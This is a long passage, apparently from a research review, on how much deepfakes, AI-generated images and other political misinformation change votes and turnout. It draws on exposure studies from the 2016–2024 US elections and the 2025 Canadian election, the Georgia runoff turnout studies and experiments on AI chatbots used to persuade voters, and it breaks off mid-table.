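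General warnings that deepfakes exist seem to help least, judging by the Utah results on familiarity. Barari and colleagues are more hopeful about education, because participants with the highest digital literacy detected fakes much better. However, these participants differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that a short course would help as much. A specific warning is more likely to help. In Barton's mock election, students who had been told about voter suppression in advance were apparently unaffected by the false cancellation email, though the groups were very small.

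A viewer who learns from a label that a campaign invented footage of its opponent may also think less of the campaign, which would reduce or reverse the ad's benefit. Researchers will miss this if they ask only about the politician in the video. To estimate the effect on a vote, they need to ask about both candidates or ask people to choose between them.

### What an immediate questionnaire can show about a later vote

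Forced-exposure experiments are best at comparing messages. If similar people see fake video and fake text under the same conditions, their unnatural attention affects both results, and the difference between the two is still informative. The finding that deepfakes do roughly as much damage as text is therefore more likely to hold outside the laboratory than any estimate of that damage in points.

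The numbers probably overstate the effect of seeing or hearing a fake once, well before an election, mainly because participants answer before they have had time to forget. The timing of a fake can therefore matter more than its quality. Suppose a fake lowers support for a candidate by 3 percentage points among the people who see it, and the effect halves every week, as it roughly did for one of the MSNBC clips. If 50,000 voters see the fake four weeks before the election, the candidate loses about 94 votes. If they see it the day before, the candidate loses about 1,360. Both the 3 points and the rate of decay are assumptions.

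The experiments could also understate the effect of a fake that becomes a major story. Outside an experiment, a voter might see it repeatedly, hear friends discuss it and watch the candidate struggle to answer questions about it. None of the experiments reproduces these conditions, and the research on repetition is too weak to show how much they would matter.

Measuring the effect on real votes is also ethically difficult, because researchers can't responsibly deceive people about a candidate and then let them vote while still deceived. Dobber and colleagues avoided an election period and debriefed participants immediately after the questionnaire. A successful debriefing removes the deception's effect before researchers can measure it in votes. Experiments with honest ads can continue until election day, and those mostly find effects close to zero.

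## How many voters see synthetic political media, and which ones

Outside deepfake experiments, where researchers decided who saw the fake, most synthetic political images seem to reach very few voters, though an occasional one reaches millions. Studies of earlier elections found that a small minority of people, disproportionately older and conservative, saw most online political misinformation. These findings come from websites and public social media, so they are a poor guide to phone calls and private messages.

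### Why reach can matter more than persuasiveness

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how much they persuade each person. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An unremarkable message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more total effect than a very persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

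A fake that made 3 in every 1,000 viewers switch candidates would change 30 votes if it reached 10,000 people. A less persuasive fake that swayed only 1 viewer in 1,000 would change 1,000 votes if it reached a million.

The deepfake experiments fit the claim about persuasiveness. The invented Elizabeth Warren scandal did about as much damage on video as in writing, and even in a rough comparison across studies, deepfakes were only about four times as powerful as ordinary ads. A deepfake seen by a quarter as many people as an ordinary ad would therefore have about the same total effect.

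A 2024 study of vaccine content on Facebook by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined persuasion experiments with exposure data and showed how much reach can vary. The researchers used crowdsourcing and machine learning to extend the results from 18,725 participants to about 233 million American Facebook users (Allen 2025, *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*). The best predictor of a harmful effect was how strongly a story implied that vaccines endanger health, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*.

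Links that fact-checkers had flagged lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per user, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research. Unflagged sceptical links lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. The flagged links did more harm to each person who saw them, but few people saw them. An average piece of misinformation lowered intention by about 1.5 points, so a total of 0.05 points implies only about one view for every thirty users. By contrast, more than 50 million people, over a fifth of Facebook's American users, saw a single Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination.

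The totals depend on adding up effects across views. If a person's fifth sceptical article does less than the first, 2.28 points and the ratio of 46 are both too high, because people were much more likely to see several unflagged items than several flagged ones. But repeat viewing would have to weaken the effect enormously to reverse the result. The study also covered only links, so it left out videos and memes that people post directly to Facebook. In an election, the equivalent of the Tribune article might be a real clip with a misleading caption that half the country sees, while a much more shocking deepfake reaches a few thousand people.

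A fake's popularity may also be related to how persuasive it is. In experiments comparing people shown a video ad for a product with people shown a placebo ad, Tucker (2012), *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, found that ads with more views did less to make people want to buy the product. The Harmony Labs test of political videos on Facebook also found that viral videos were not reliably the more persuasive ones. If popular fakes are less persuasive than average, multiplying their audience by an average effect overstates the votes they move. But a fake with a hundred times the usual audience would still move more votes than a typical fake unless it were at most a hundredth as persuasive.

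### Who saw misinformation in earlier elections

The most detailed evidence on which voters see political misinformation comes from the 2016 and 2020 US elections, before AI image and voice tools were widely used. Most of that evidence is about websites that regularly publish false stories, so it helps identify who sees AI fakes only if those fakes reach similar people.

Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, studied the web browsing of 2,525 Americans for just over five weeks around the 2016 vote. They estimated that 44.3% of adults visited at least one untrustworthy site. But articles from these sites made up only 5.9% of the news articles people read on average, and the fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits. The most conservative tenth read an average of 91 articles from untrustworthy conservative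 sites, about a fifth of all the news they read.

Fact-checks hardly reached these readers. Of the 111 participants who read an article that fact-checkers had debunked, three also read the fact-check.

On Twitter, exposure was far more concentrated. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 accounts to American voter records and sampled posts from the accounts these people followed to estimate which political links had appeared in their feeds. Fake news sites supplied 5.0% of the links, but 1% of the people received 80% of the fake news links, and 0.1% accounted for about 80% of fake news shares.

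Among the other 99%, the average person's feed got only 1.18% of its political links from fake news sites. This is much lower than 5.0%, partly because it excludes the heaviest users and partly because it gives every person equal weight, as an election does. The 5.0% figure weights every link equally, so one of the heaviest consumers of fake news, who typically had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feed, counts nearly a hundred times as much as the median person, who had 49.

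Suppose 1,000 voters see fakes a total of 10,000 times. If the views are spread evenly, each voter sees ten. If they are as concentrated as fake news was on Twitter, ten voters see 800 each and the other 990 see about two each. Most of the views then go to people who have only ten votes between them. A large total number of views can therefore come mostly from a small number of voters, who may have made up their minds long ago.

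Even the figures for ordinary users involve a good deal of guesswork. Grinberg and colleagues, again leaving out the heaviest users, estimated that an average of 204 fake news links appeared in each person's feed during the last month of the campaign. Assuming that people see 5% of what appears in their feeds, the average person saw about ten of these links.

Heavier exposure was mostly on the right. Fake news sites supplied at least 5% of the political links in the feeds of 16.3% of people on the right and 2.5% of people on the left. Older people and people whose feeds contained more political news had higher shares of links from fake news sites. Voters in swing states also had slightly higher shares, by less than one percentage point.

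The audience for a Russian influence campaign on Twitter in the same election was similar. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, mostly people who identified strongly as Republicans.

Fewer Americans visited untrustworthy websites in 2020 than in 2016. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) repeated the browsing study with 1,151 Americans and found that 26.2% had visited one, even though its list of sites was more than three times as long as the 2016 list. The share was 36.2% among Trump supporters and 17.8% among Biden supporters. People aged 65 and over were about twice as likely to visit as people under 30. Scaled up to the whole country, the results still imply that nearly 68 million Americans made 1.5 billion visits.

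By 2024, the share of people visiting untrustworthy websites had fallen to about 16%, according to *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), which is notes on a conference talk by Dahlke. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* adds that the people who still visited these sites did so more often.

That study also counted visits to untrustworthy sites with AI-generated content. These sites reached more people than before but received a small fraction of visits to untrustworthy sites. Their visitors did not differ much by age or party, so the audience for AI content may be less skewed by age and party than the audience for older kinds of misinformation. However, with so few visits to compare, a survey of 1,069 people could easily miss a difference.

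Partisan websites posing as local news outlets can be numerous and still reach few people. In June 2024 the ratings company NewsGuard counted 1,264 of them, slightly more than the number of genuine local news outlets. Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?* cites this count alongside a Stanford study that found fewer than 4% of Americans had viewed such a site in the months around an election.

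### Counts of synthetic images

Two large studies have searched election posts for AI-generated images. The first, *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), covered about 2.5 million images posted about the US election between July and September 2024. The AI model GPT-4o classified 12.3% of them as AI-generated.

The true share was probably lower. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a set of images, half of them AI-generated, and its score is consistent with misclassifying about 4% of each half. Most images on X are not AI-generated, so even a small error rate on genuine images produces many false positives. If GPT-4o misclassified 4% of each kind, it would measure a true share of 9% as 12.3%.

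About 10% of image sharers posted 80% of the AI images. Chen and colleagues concluded that AI content was less concentrated than fake news in 2016, when 0.1% of people did about 80% of the sharing. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the 10% is a share of people who posted images, while the 0.1% is a share of all the voters Grinberg and colleagues followed, and the median voter posted only about once every ten days. Ten per cent of the image sharers is at most about 41,000 accounts, or 1.3% of the 3.1 million in the dataset.

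Chen and colleagues also examined the 128 accounts whose AI images most often drew many retweets. Of these, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. More than four fifths paid for X Premium, which gives their replies priority, and the group looked more automated than other accounts that shared AI images. These findings describe the accounts that posted the images, and the people who saw them may differ.

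The second study, *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026), did count views. It defines a deepfake as any AI-generated image, whether or not it shows a real person. The researchers collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around the election on the 28th. Their software marked 5.9% of the images as synthetic, and 7.9% of those on X.

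Synthetic images got 0.5% of views on X, and politically harmful ones got 0.1%. If the 7.9% share of images and the 0.5% share of views refer to the same posts, the average synthetic image got about a seventeenth as many views as the average other image. One likely reason is that the accounts posting the most synthetic images had modest followings, while accounts with many followers posted few.

About half of the synthetic images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Attacks on politicians mostly got few views. Realistic fabrications, which look like news photographs of events that never happened, were rarer but got more views than most other kinds of political image. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that a few credible fabrications are a greater danger than a large volume of synthetic images. That seems reasonable, although view counts don't show how many people believed the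 pictures.

Right-leaning accounts seemed to use synthetic images more than twice as often as left-leaning ones, but much of that gap reflects which platform people used.

| Platform | Synthetic share of left-leaning accounts' images | Synthetic share of right-leaning accounts' images |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Bluesky | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| All three platforms | 3.9% | 9.2% |

Synthetic images were more common on X for both groups. Nearly all the right-leaning posts came from X, while more than half of the left-leaning ones came from Bluesky. Among X users alone, the share of synthetic images was only about one and a half times as high for right-leaning accounts as for left-leaning ones. Reddit had too few posts to compare the two groups.

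In a test on posts from the same platforms, the software correctly classified 99.2% of real images but only 77.9% of synthetic ones. Livernoche and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative, which is true of the overall figure, since correcting for both kinds of error raises it from 5.9% to about 6.6%. But on Bluesky, where synthetic images were rare, the software probably mislabeled more real images than synthetic ones, and the same correction lowers the share from 2.2% to 1.8%.

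The Canadian and American percentages don't show that AI images became less common between 2024 and 2025. The two teams studied different countries, with different detection software and search terms. Neither team measured video or audio.

A few synthetic posts reach enormous audiences. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (2024) identified 556 posts with synthetic images or videos, not all of them political, from December 2022 to September 2023. They had more than 1.5 billion views in total, an average of about 2.7 million each. The posts were found through Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to other people's posts. Users are unlikely to correct a post that hardly anyone has seen, so the sample consists largely of popular posts. The results are therefore compatible with the Canadian finding that most synthetic images get little attention. The average can also be misleading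 because a single popular post may get more views than thousands of ordinary ones.

AI alone doesn't seem to make an image popular. *The Meme Is the Message* (2024) analysed 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 US election and found that whether an image was a meme predicted likes and comments better than whether AI had made it. Purely synthetic images got less engagement, but AI images did well when somebody had turned them into memes, which still required a person to choose an image and find a joke that others would recognise.

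### What the counts miss

The browsing studies recorded only the pages that people opened in a web browser. If someone scrolled past a false headline or a fake video on Facebook, the log showed only a visit to Facebook. The studies recorded nothing from apps, which could explain why 34.2% of participants visited an untrustworthy site on a computer in 2020 but only 13% did so on a phone or tablet.

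Moore and colleagues note that part of the fall from 44% to 16% may therefore reflect people moving from websites to feeds and apps, where they could still see the same falsehoods. But they found that visits to mainstream news sites stayed about the same between 2016 and 2020, so people had not simply stopped reading news in their browsers.

Private messages are even harder to observe. Stanford University (2023), in an article about the 2020 study, mentions that misinformation could have moved to encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal. Dilip, the trader in Jaipur, got his AI memes from friends on WhatsApp, and the counts above would have missed them. This gap matters most in countries where people share much of their political material in private groups.

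Phone calls have no public view count. The FCC could count the fake Biden calls only because it obtained the companies' records. A study of social media would have missed those calls and the millions of voice-clone calls to Indian voters.

Calls also reach a different kind of audience because the caller chooses the list of numbers. A campaign that calls each number once spreads exposure fairly evenly across that list, so the finding that 1% of people see most misinformation can't be applied to robocalls.

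None of these studies covers television, where a campaign can buy an audience for an AI-made ad. They also leave out people who learn about a fake from the news. Far more people must have heard about the Biden call from journalists than received it. Most of those who heard about it from journalists learned at the same time that it was fake, so the coverage could hardly have tricked them into skipping the primary. News coverage of a fake scandal might do more harm, because a deepfake can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers know it is fake. A useful count would separate people who saw a fake on its own from people who saw it with a correction.

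Social media companies could fill many of these gaps because they hold records of what their users see. Moore and colleagues say that the companies rarely share such data with misinformation researchers, and some access has worsened. In 2023 X shut down the data service behind a widely used tool for detecting automated accounts, so Chen and colleagues could check only accounts created before that May. Livernoche and colleagues had to pay X for a data subscription, and they could see how many views each post had but not who viewed it. So the 0.1% of views that went to harmful political fakes could have come from undecided voters in close districts, committed partisans, or people outside Canada who couldn't vote.

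## Whether misinformation seen mostly by committed voters can change a result

In the US elections of 2016 and 2020, a small group of strong partisans saw most of the online political misinformation. Sceptics infer that it was unlikely to have changed a result, because these people had already decided how to vote. The evidence mostly supports them on vote choice but is less clear on turnout. In the best-studied case, Georgia's Senate runoffs of January 2021, a false claim may have lost votes for the side that spread it.

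### The argument that there are few votes to move

Suppose a partisan conservative website publishes a false story that the Democratic candidate is gravely ill. Its regular readers may well believe it, but few of them would have voted for the Democrat anyway. An undecided voter who believed it might vote differently, but probably doesn't visit the site. Even when a message reaches someone persuadable, it seldom changes a vote. In *New NYT*, a post introducing his newspaper column on the subject, Nyhan said a growing number of studies had found that most political persuasion has almost no effect.

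Misinformation seen mostly by committed voters could still change a result. Some people in a partisan audience may be undecided. Falsehoods could also make committed voters more or less likely to vote. They could decide a party primary, where most voters are partisans. And politicians or journalists could repeat them to a much wider public.

### Whether false stories changed votes in 2016

The most direct test is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, by Gregory Eady and colleagues. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then found out how each person had voted. They also collected the posts that had appeared in each person's feed to check whether people who saw more Russian posts moved further towards Trump.

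The estimated effect of the posts was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. The researchers also used a broader measure that counted people who abandoned their first choice by staying home or voting for a third party. That estimate was also slightly unfavourable to Trump and close to zero.

The top of the confidence interval is a shift of 0.78 points from Clinton to Trump among Twitter users. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, but only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a shift of that size would have moved the margin across the whole electorate by about a third of a point. Trump's margin in Wisconsin, one of several states Clinton would have needed, was larger, at 0.77 points.

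Eady and colleagues did not randomise who saw the posts, so they say they can't be confident that the relationship is causal. Their results also depend mostly on strong Republicans, who saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. The researchers acknowledge that the same posts might have affected another audience differently. So the study is good evidence that this campaign moved few votes, but weak evidence about how it would have affected undecided voters.

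In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) asked how persuasive false stories would have had to be to change the result. They surveyed Americans about false headlines from the campaign, mixed with placebo headlines that had never circulated. People claimed to remember the placebos about as often as the false headlines that had circulated, according to Chicago Booth's *Did Fake News Swing the Election for Trump?* Allcott and Gentzkow concluded that just over 1% of people truly remembered the average false story.

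Of the false stories tracked in one study, the average American saw and remembered 0.92 that favoured Trump and 0.23 that favoured Clinton, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much fake news is needed to swing an election?* (2017). To change the outcome, one story would have had to win over about 0.7% of the Clinton voters and non-voters who saw it. Stanford News (2017) reported that such a story would be as persuasive as 36 television campaign ads.

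Those figures imply that one ad wins over about 0.02% of its viewers. If a false story were as persuasive as one ad, the average American's 0.69 extra pro-Trump stories would have moved about 0.013% of votes, or one in 7,500. If people had actually seen ten times as many stories as they remembered, the figure would be only 0.13%.

The finding depends heavily on the comparison with ads. In the 2016 experiments by Coppock and colleagues, one ad moved vote intention by an estimated 0.7 points, about what Allcott and Gentzkow say a false story would have needed to change the election result. That estimate was not statistically significant and probably overstates the effect on real votes, but it means the required effect isn't absurdly large. A believable story about a crime or an illness could also persuade people more than an ad that repeats familiar claims. Gentzkow told Stanford News that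 people can develop a negative view of a candidate without remembering any particular story.

The title of a 2020 paper by Guess, Lockett and colleagues states its conclusion: *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*. They wrote that many claims about the effects of false news "may be overstated, or, at the very least, misunderstood". Research on fact-checks shows the same gap between belief and behaviour.

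### Evidence that some votes did move

Gunther, Beck and Nisbet argued that false stories may have kept Clinton from winning the presidency. After the 2016 election, they asked 585 people who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 whether they believed each of three false stories, including one that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. Of those who believed none, 89% had voted for Clinton, compared with 61% of those who believed one and 17% of those who believed two or three. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as party, ideology and feelings about the candidates.

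Obama voters are a good group to study because they were not committed Republicans. But the survey took place after the election, so the belief may have followed the vote. Someone who rejected Clinton over trade or immigration would be more willing to believe that she was ill or had armed terrorists, and might tell a pollster so to justify the choice. Adjusting for people's feelings about Clinton doesn't solve this, because the same survey measured those feelings. The study shows that people who defected were more likely to believe false stories, but it doesn't establish that the stories made them defect.

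Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe had a better way to separate cause from effect. They compared how the populist vote changed between the 2013 and 2018 elections in mainly Italian-speaking and mainly German-speaking towns in Trentino-Alto Adige, a region in northern Italy. False stories about Italian politics circulate mostly in Italian, so German speakers see fewer of them for reasons unrelated to their views of populist parties.

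One study found that exposure to false news was associated with more votes for populist parties, but that less than half of this relationship was causal. The rest arose because people who already supported populists sought out such stories. This is some of the best evidence that misinformation can change votes, but it also supports the sceptics' point that misinformation is seen mostly by committed voters.

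The study's weakness is that language affects much more than exposure to false news. Italian speakers also watch Italian television, follow Italian politicians on Facebook and hear more of the populist parties' honest campaigning. South Tyrol's German speakers have a regional party of their own, which gives them less reason to switch to a national one. If populist campaigns in Italian became more effective between 2013 and 2018, the study's estimate of the effect of false stories could include the effect of those campaigns.

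Even if a fake persuades undecided voters, a partisan audience may contain too few of them to change the result. Suppose 200,000 people in a state see a fake and 5% of them are undecided. If it persuades 2% of those 10,000 voters, the candidate it favors gains 200 votes. That could decide a close state legislative race, but it would very rarely decide a race for governor.

### Raising turnout among committed voters

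Not all committed voters turn out. Suppose a fake reaches 100,000 firm supporters of one candidate and raises their turnout from 80% to 81%. The candidate gains 1,000 votes without anyone changing their mind.

Television ads seem to work partly by changing who votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti studied presidential campaigns from 2004 to 2012 and estimated that seeing 21 more Democratic than Republican ads raised the Democratic share of the vote by 0.3 percentage points. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes this largely to the ads mobilising supporters and demobilising opponents. An ad can therefore help a candidate even if it persuades nobody to switch.

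It's less clear that misinformation raises turnout. The people who see most of it tend to be politically engaged, and many already vote in nearly every election. If 95% of a group would vote anyway, even a perfect message could raise turnout by only five points, while a discouraging one has much more room to lower it. A fake that angers a candidate's supporters would probably add more votes among those who often skip elections, but these people also tend to follow politics less and see fewer political posts.

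If the posts had mobilised wavering Trump supporters who would otherwise have stayed home, the broader measure in the Russian Twitter study should also have shown a shift in Trump's favour, but it did not.

### Lowering it: the Georgia runoffs of 2021

After Trump lost the 2020 election, he and his allies claimed that Democrats had stolen it in Georgia and other states. On 5 January 2021, Georgia held two runoff elections that would decide which party controlled the US Senate. The Republican candidates, David Perdue and Kelly Loeffler, needed votes from people who had heard Trump say that Georgia's elections were rigged.

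Some of those people were wavering. Boise State Public Radio (2020) carried a report from a pro-Trump rally in Atlanta, where Missy Landers, a demonstrator and the sort of reliable Republican the party was counting on, said she had always voted but now felt that "we need to know what's going on".

*Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout in the 2021 Georgia runoff election* (Green, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election were less likely to vote in the runoff. The researchers matched Twitter accounts to Georgia's voter records, which show who voted. Their main analysis covered 7,324 people who were active on Twitter before and after the November election. Of these, 558 had liked or shared posts promoting the claims, and 1,071 had liked or shared posts debunking them.

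The researchers compared each person's turnout in the runoff with their turnout in November, adjusting for race, gender, party, past voting and how often the person liked or shared Trump's own posts. People who endorsed debunking posts were 2.4 percentage points more likely to vote than expected. For people who endorsed fraud claims, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 1.4, which is compatible with no effect. People who endorsed more of these posts showed a small, marginally significant fall in turnout.

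The comparison could understate any discouraging effect. In a December 2020 poll, 77% of Republicans said there had been widespread fraud, so many people who never posted about it must also have believed it. Green and colleagues were therefore partly comparing vocal believers with quiet ones. If the claims discouraged both equally, comparing them would show no effect.

A second study, *Can Elite Allegations of Election Fraud Demobilize Supporters?* (Fraga, Peskowitz and Szewczyk, 2025), looked at Trump's supporters as a whole. It used survey data to predict how likely each voter was to support Trump, based on the voter's characteristics. The study drew on records of more than 7.6 million registered voters, according to *Trump’s election fraud allegations linked to temporary decline in voter turnout* (Dolan, 2024). Turnout in the runoff fell by an estimated 1.7 percentage points more among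 Trump's supporters than among other voters. It also fell by 0.7 to 1.3 points more in precincts where Trump was more popular.

About 2.46 million Georgians voted for Trump in November 2020, and 1.7% of them is roughly 42,000 people. Perdue lost his runoff by about 55,000 votes and Loeffler lost hers by about 93,000. By this rough calculation, the missing voters would not have saved either seat, even if the fraud claims caused the whole decline, though a modest error in the estimate could change the answer for Perdue.

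The fraud claims probably didn't cause all of it. Trump wasn't on the ballot in January, and some of his supporters may care little about other Republicans. Others may have thought Perdue and Loeffler hadn't fought hard enough for him, or felt dejected after losing. Democrats may also have run a better turnout campaign. Neither study could separate these causes, although both adjusted for past voting.

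Georgia's 2008 Senate runoff is one reason to doubt that defeat alone explains the decline. It also came soon after a Republican lost the presidency, when Obama beat John McCain. The Republican Senate candidate, Saxby Chambliss, had led by three points in the first round and won the runoff by almost 15. But the two elections differed in many other ways, including the candidates and how much both parties spent.

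Dolan reports that the gap in turnout had shrunk to less than a percentage point by Georgia's next Senate runoff, in 2022. Fraga and colleagues conclude that fraud allegations can discourage some people from voting, but that the effects are modest and short-lived.

The claims came from a sitting president and dominated the news for two months, so a single fake would rarely have a comparable effect. But the case shows how a false claim seen mostly by committed voters could still matter, by changing whether they vote. A fabricated video of officials stuffing ballot boxes might make a party's supporters angry enough to vote, or convince them that voting is pointless. The Georgia evidence suggests that discouragement is more likely, although it only weakly supports a causal link.

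### Party primaries

A false story that only Republicans see could matter most in a Republican primary. Suppose 50,000 Republicans in a state regularly read false partisan stories, and all of them vote in both the primary and the general election. They would be 5% of the electorate in a general election with a million voters, but 25% in a primary with 200,000. They are also easier to persuade in a primary, because they can switch between two Republicans without abandoning their party.

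No study seems to have measured the effect of misinformation on a primary vote. Kalla and Broockman's review of campaign experiments found a larger average effect in primaries than in general elections, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Much partisan misinformation is also useless in a primary. For example, a story that Clinton sold weapons to terrorists gives a Republican no reason to prefer one Republican candidate to another. Fakes about rivals in the same party are the danger, but most research on who sees misinformation doesn't count them separately.

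### Reaching everyone else through politicians and the press

Twitter users who saw Russian posts mostly saw them because ordinary people they followed had shared them, rather than because they followed a Russian account. In the last month of the 2016 campaign, the average person in the Eady study had only about four Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. A falsehood that journalists or politicians repeat can therefore reach far more people than it would on its own.

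Green and colleagues say essentially the whole country was exposed to the 2020 fraud claims, because leading Republicans promoted them and the press covered them constantly. Only just over a third of Trump supporters visited an untrustworthy website around that election, so most people who believed it was stolen can't have needed such a site to learn of the claim.

Corrections spread less widely. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found in *Inattention and Differential Exposure* that few Americans had a one-sided online news diet around the 2020 and 2022 elections, but media reports questioning claims of election fraud often failed to reach the public. So people can remain misinformed even if they don't get their news from only one side.

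When a president or the evening news repeats a false claim, it reaches many undecided voters, so the argument about committed audiences largely does not apply. This route is also the hardest to study, because if everyone has heard a claim, researchers have no unexposed group for comparison. Sceptics can fairly reply that most of the effect comes from the politician or broadcaster, and that a leader with such an audience can spread a false claim without synthetic media.

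The reaction to a foreign campaign can also have an effect. Eady and colleagues note that the Russian operation's posts may have mattered less than the American argument about whether the operation had worked. That argument could damage trust in elections even if the posts changed no votes.

### Months of exposure

Even if one false story has little effect on voters, hundreds seen over several months may have more. Two large experiments tested long exposure to social media during a US campaign, but neither isolated the effect of misinformation.

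Before the 2020 election, a team led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow recruited about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users who agreed to deactivate an account for money. The researchers randomly assigned some to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election and the rest for only one week. The longer break had almost no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates. Leaving Facebook may have made people slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the team had set in advance.

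Leaving a platform removes its false stories along with its real news, ads, friends' opinions and other content. If misinformation on Facebook were changing many votes in the last weeks of a campaign, people who left should have voted noticeably differently, unless losing the other content had the opposite effect. The experiment can't detect effects that happened before people left. As Chmel and colleagues point out, people who give up social media keep the opinions they got from it, and studies of people who start using it tend to find larger political effects. People who left could also still hear false stories from friends who stayed.

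Chmel and colleagues ran the second experiment, which added content instead of removing it. In August 2024 they recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. They asked some to follow five progressive creators who posted mostly about politics, and others to follow five creators who posted about subjects like food, travel and comedy. A control group got no recommendations. To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some of them $20 for passing a quiz every two weeks.

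The table compares people who took quizzes about political creators with two other groups. It shows the differences in the share who later reported voting for the Democrat, adjusted for participants' earlier views and characteristics, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

| Contest | Compared with no recommendations (percentage points) | Compared with non-political creators (percentage points) |
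|---|---|---|
| President | +3.1 (±4.5) | +6.0 (±5.3) |
| House | −2.3 (±4.9) | −1.6 (±5.5) |
| Senate | −0.6 (±5.7) | −6.7 (±6.7) |

A six-point gain for Kamala Harris is very large by the standards of campaign research, but it comes from comparing people who followed political creators with people who followed non-political ones. About half of the gap arose because the followers of non-political creators became less likely to vote for her than the control group. Chmel and colleagues suggest that these followers spent more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well there. Compared with the control group, following political creators gained Harris about three points, a difference that could be due to chance.

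The Senate result is another reason for caution. The group that was six points more likely to report voting for Harris was almost seven points less likely to report voting for a Democratic senator, and it's hard to see why progressive videos would do both. Only about 260 people in each group reported their presidential vote, so six points is about 16 people. Chmel and colleagues are also cautious about the presidential result because the other contests didn't match it. They have stronger evidence that the creators moved people's policy views and opinions of the parties to the left.

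The creators had no significant effect on turnout, which the researchers checked against voter records for many participants. This is further evidence that a steady supply of partisan content does not bring many more supporters to the polls, although turnout in 2024 was already unusually high.

Even if the creators did win votes for Harris, fakes might not. Participants watched a typical creator 11 to 15 times over more than four months, and the creators seemed to persuade people most when viewers trusted them and felt connected to them. Viewers have no such relationship with an unknown account that posts a fake. The videos were also not deepfakes, and the researchers paid people to keep watching, whereas people outside an experiment can scroll past a political creator they dislike.

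The experiment also assigned creators at random, so progressive videos reached people who would not have chosen them. The effects seemed larger among people whose views the videos contradicted. This fits the sceptics' argument, because partisan misinformation normally reaches people who already agree with it. A fake would have a better chance of changing votes if a creator with a politically mixed following shared and vouched for it.

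## Whether AI callers and chatbots that hold a conversation persuade more

Unlike a recorded call or a fake video, a conversational AI system responds to each voter, for example by answering a question about taxes or countering an objection. In experiments, talking to an AI has usually changed people's stated opinions more than reading a message did, and has led some people to sign petitions or give money. But the researchers paid participants to talk. When campaigns text voters, only about one in a hundred seems to have a conversation with the AI, and nobody appears to have published a randomised test of whether those conversations change real votes.

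### How campaigns use conversational AI

An AI caller transcribes what the voter says, sends the transcript and the campaign's instructions to a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), and speaks the model's reply in a synthetic voice. A texting system works the same way but doesn't need the transcription or the voice.

In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began phoning voters with an AI caller named Ashley, which had a deliberately robotic voice and told people it was an AI. Two months later the FCC applied the consent rules for robocalls to AI voices. Most of the conversational outreach that journalists described in 2026 was by text.

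In AI campaign texting, a person usually writes the first text and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, uses it although he calls himself "personally pretty against AI", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Tom Carroll, who runs the AI texting company Convos, told NPR that it worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was about halfway to its goal of 100 for 2026. Convos' chatbots draw only on material such as a candidate's website and past remarks, Deseret News (2026) reports. Nathan Rifkin, whose company sells conventional texting to progressive groups, warned that people can still lead a chatbot to say "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice.

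### Experiments during real elections

The best evidence on candidates comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025). During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where they also told some chatbots not to use facts and evidence.

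The table shows how far apart the two chatbots left their audiences.

| Election | Gap in candidate preference (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval | Gap without facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 4.2 |
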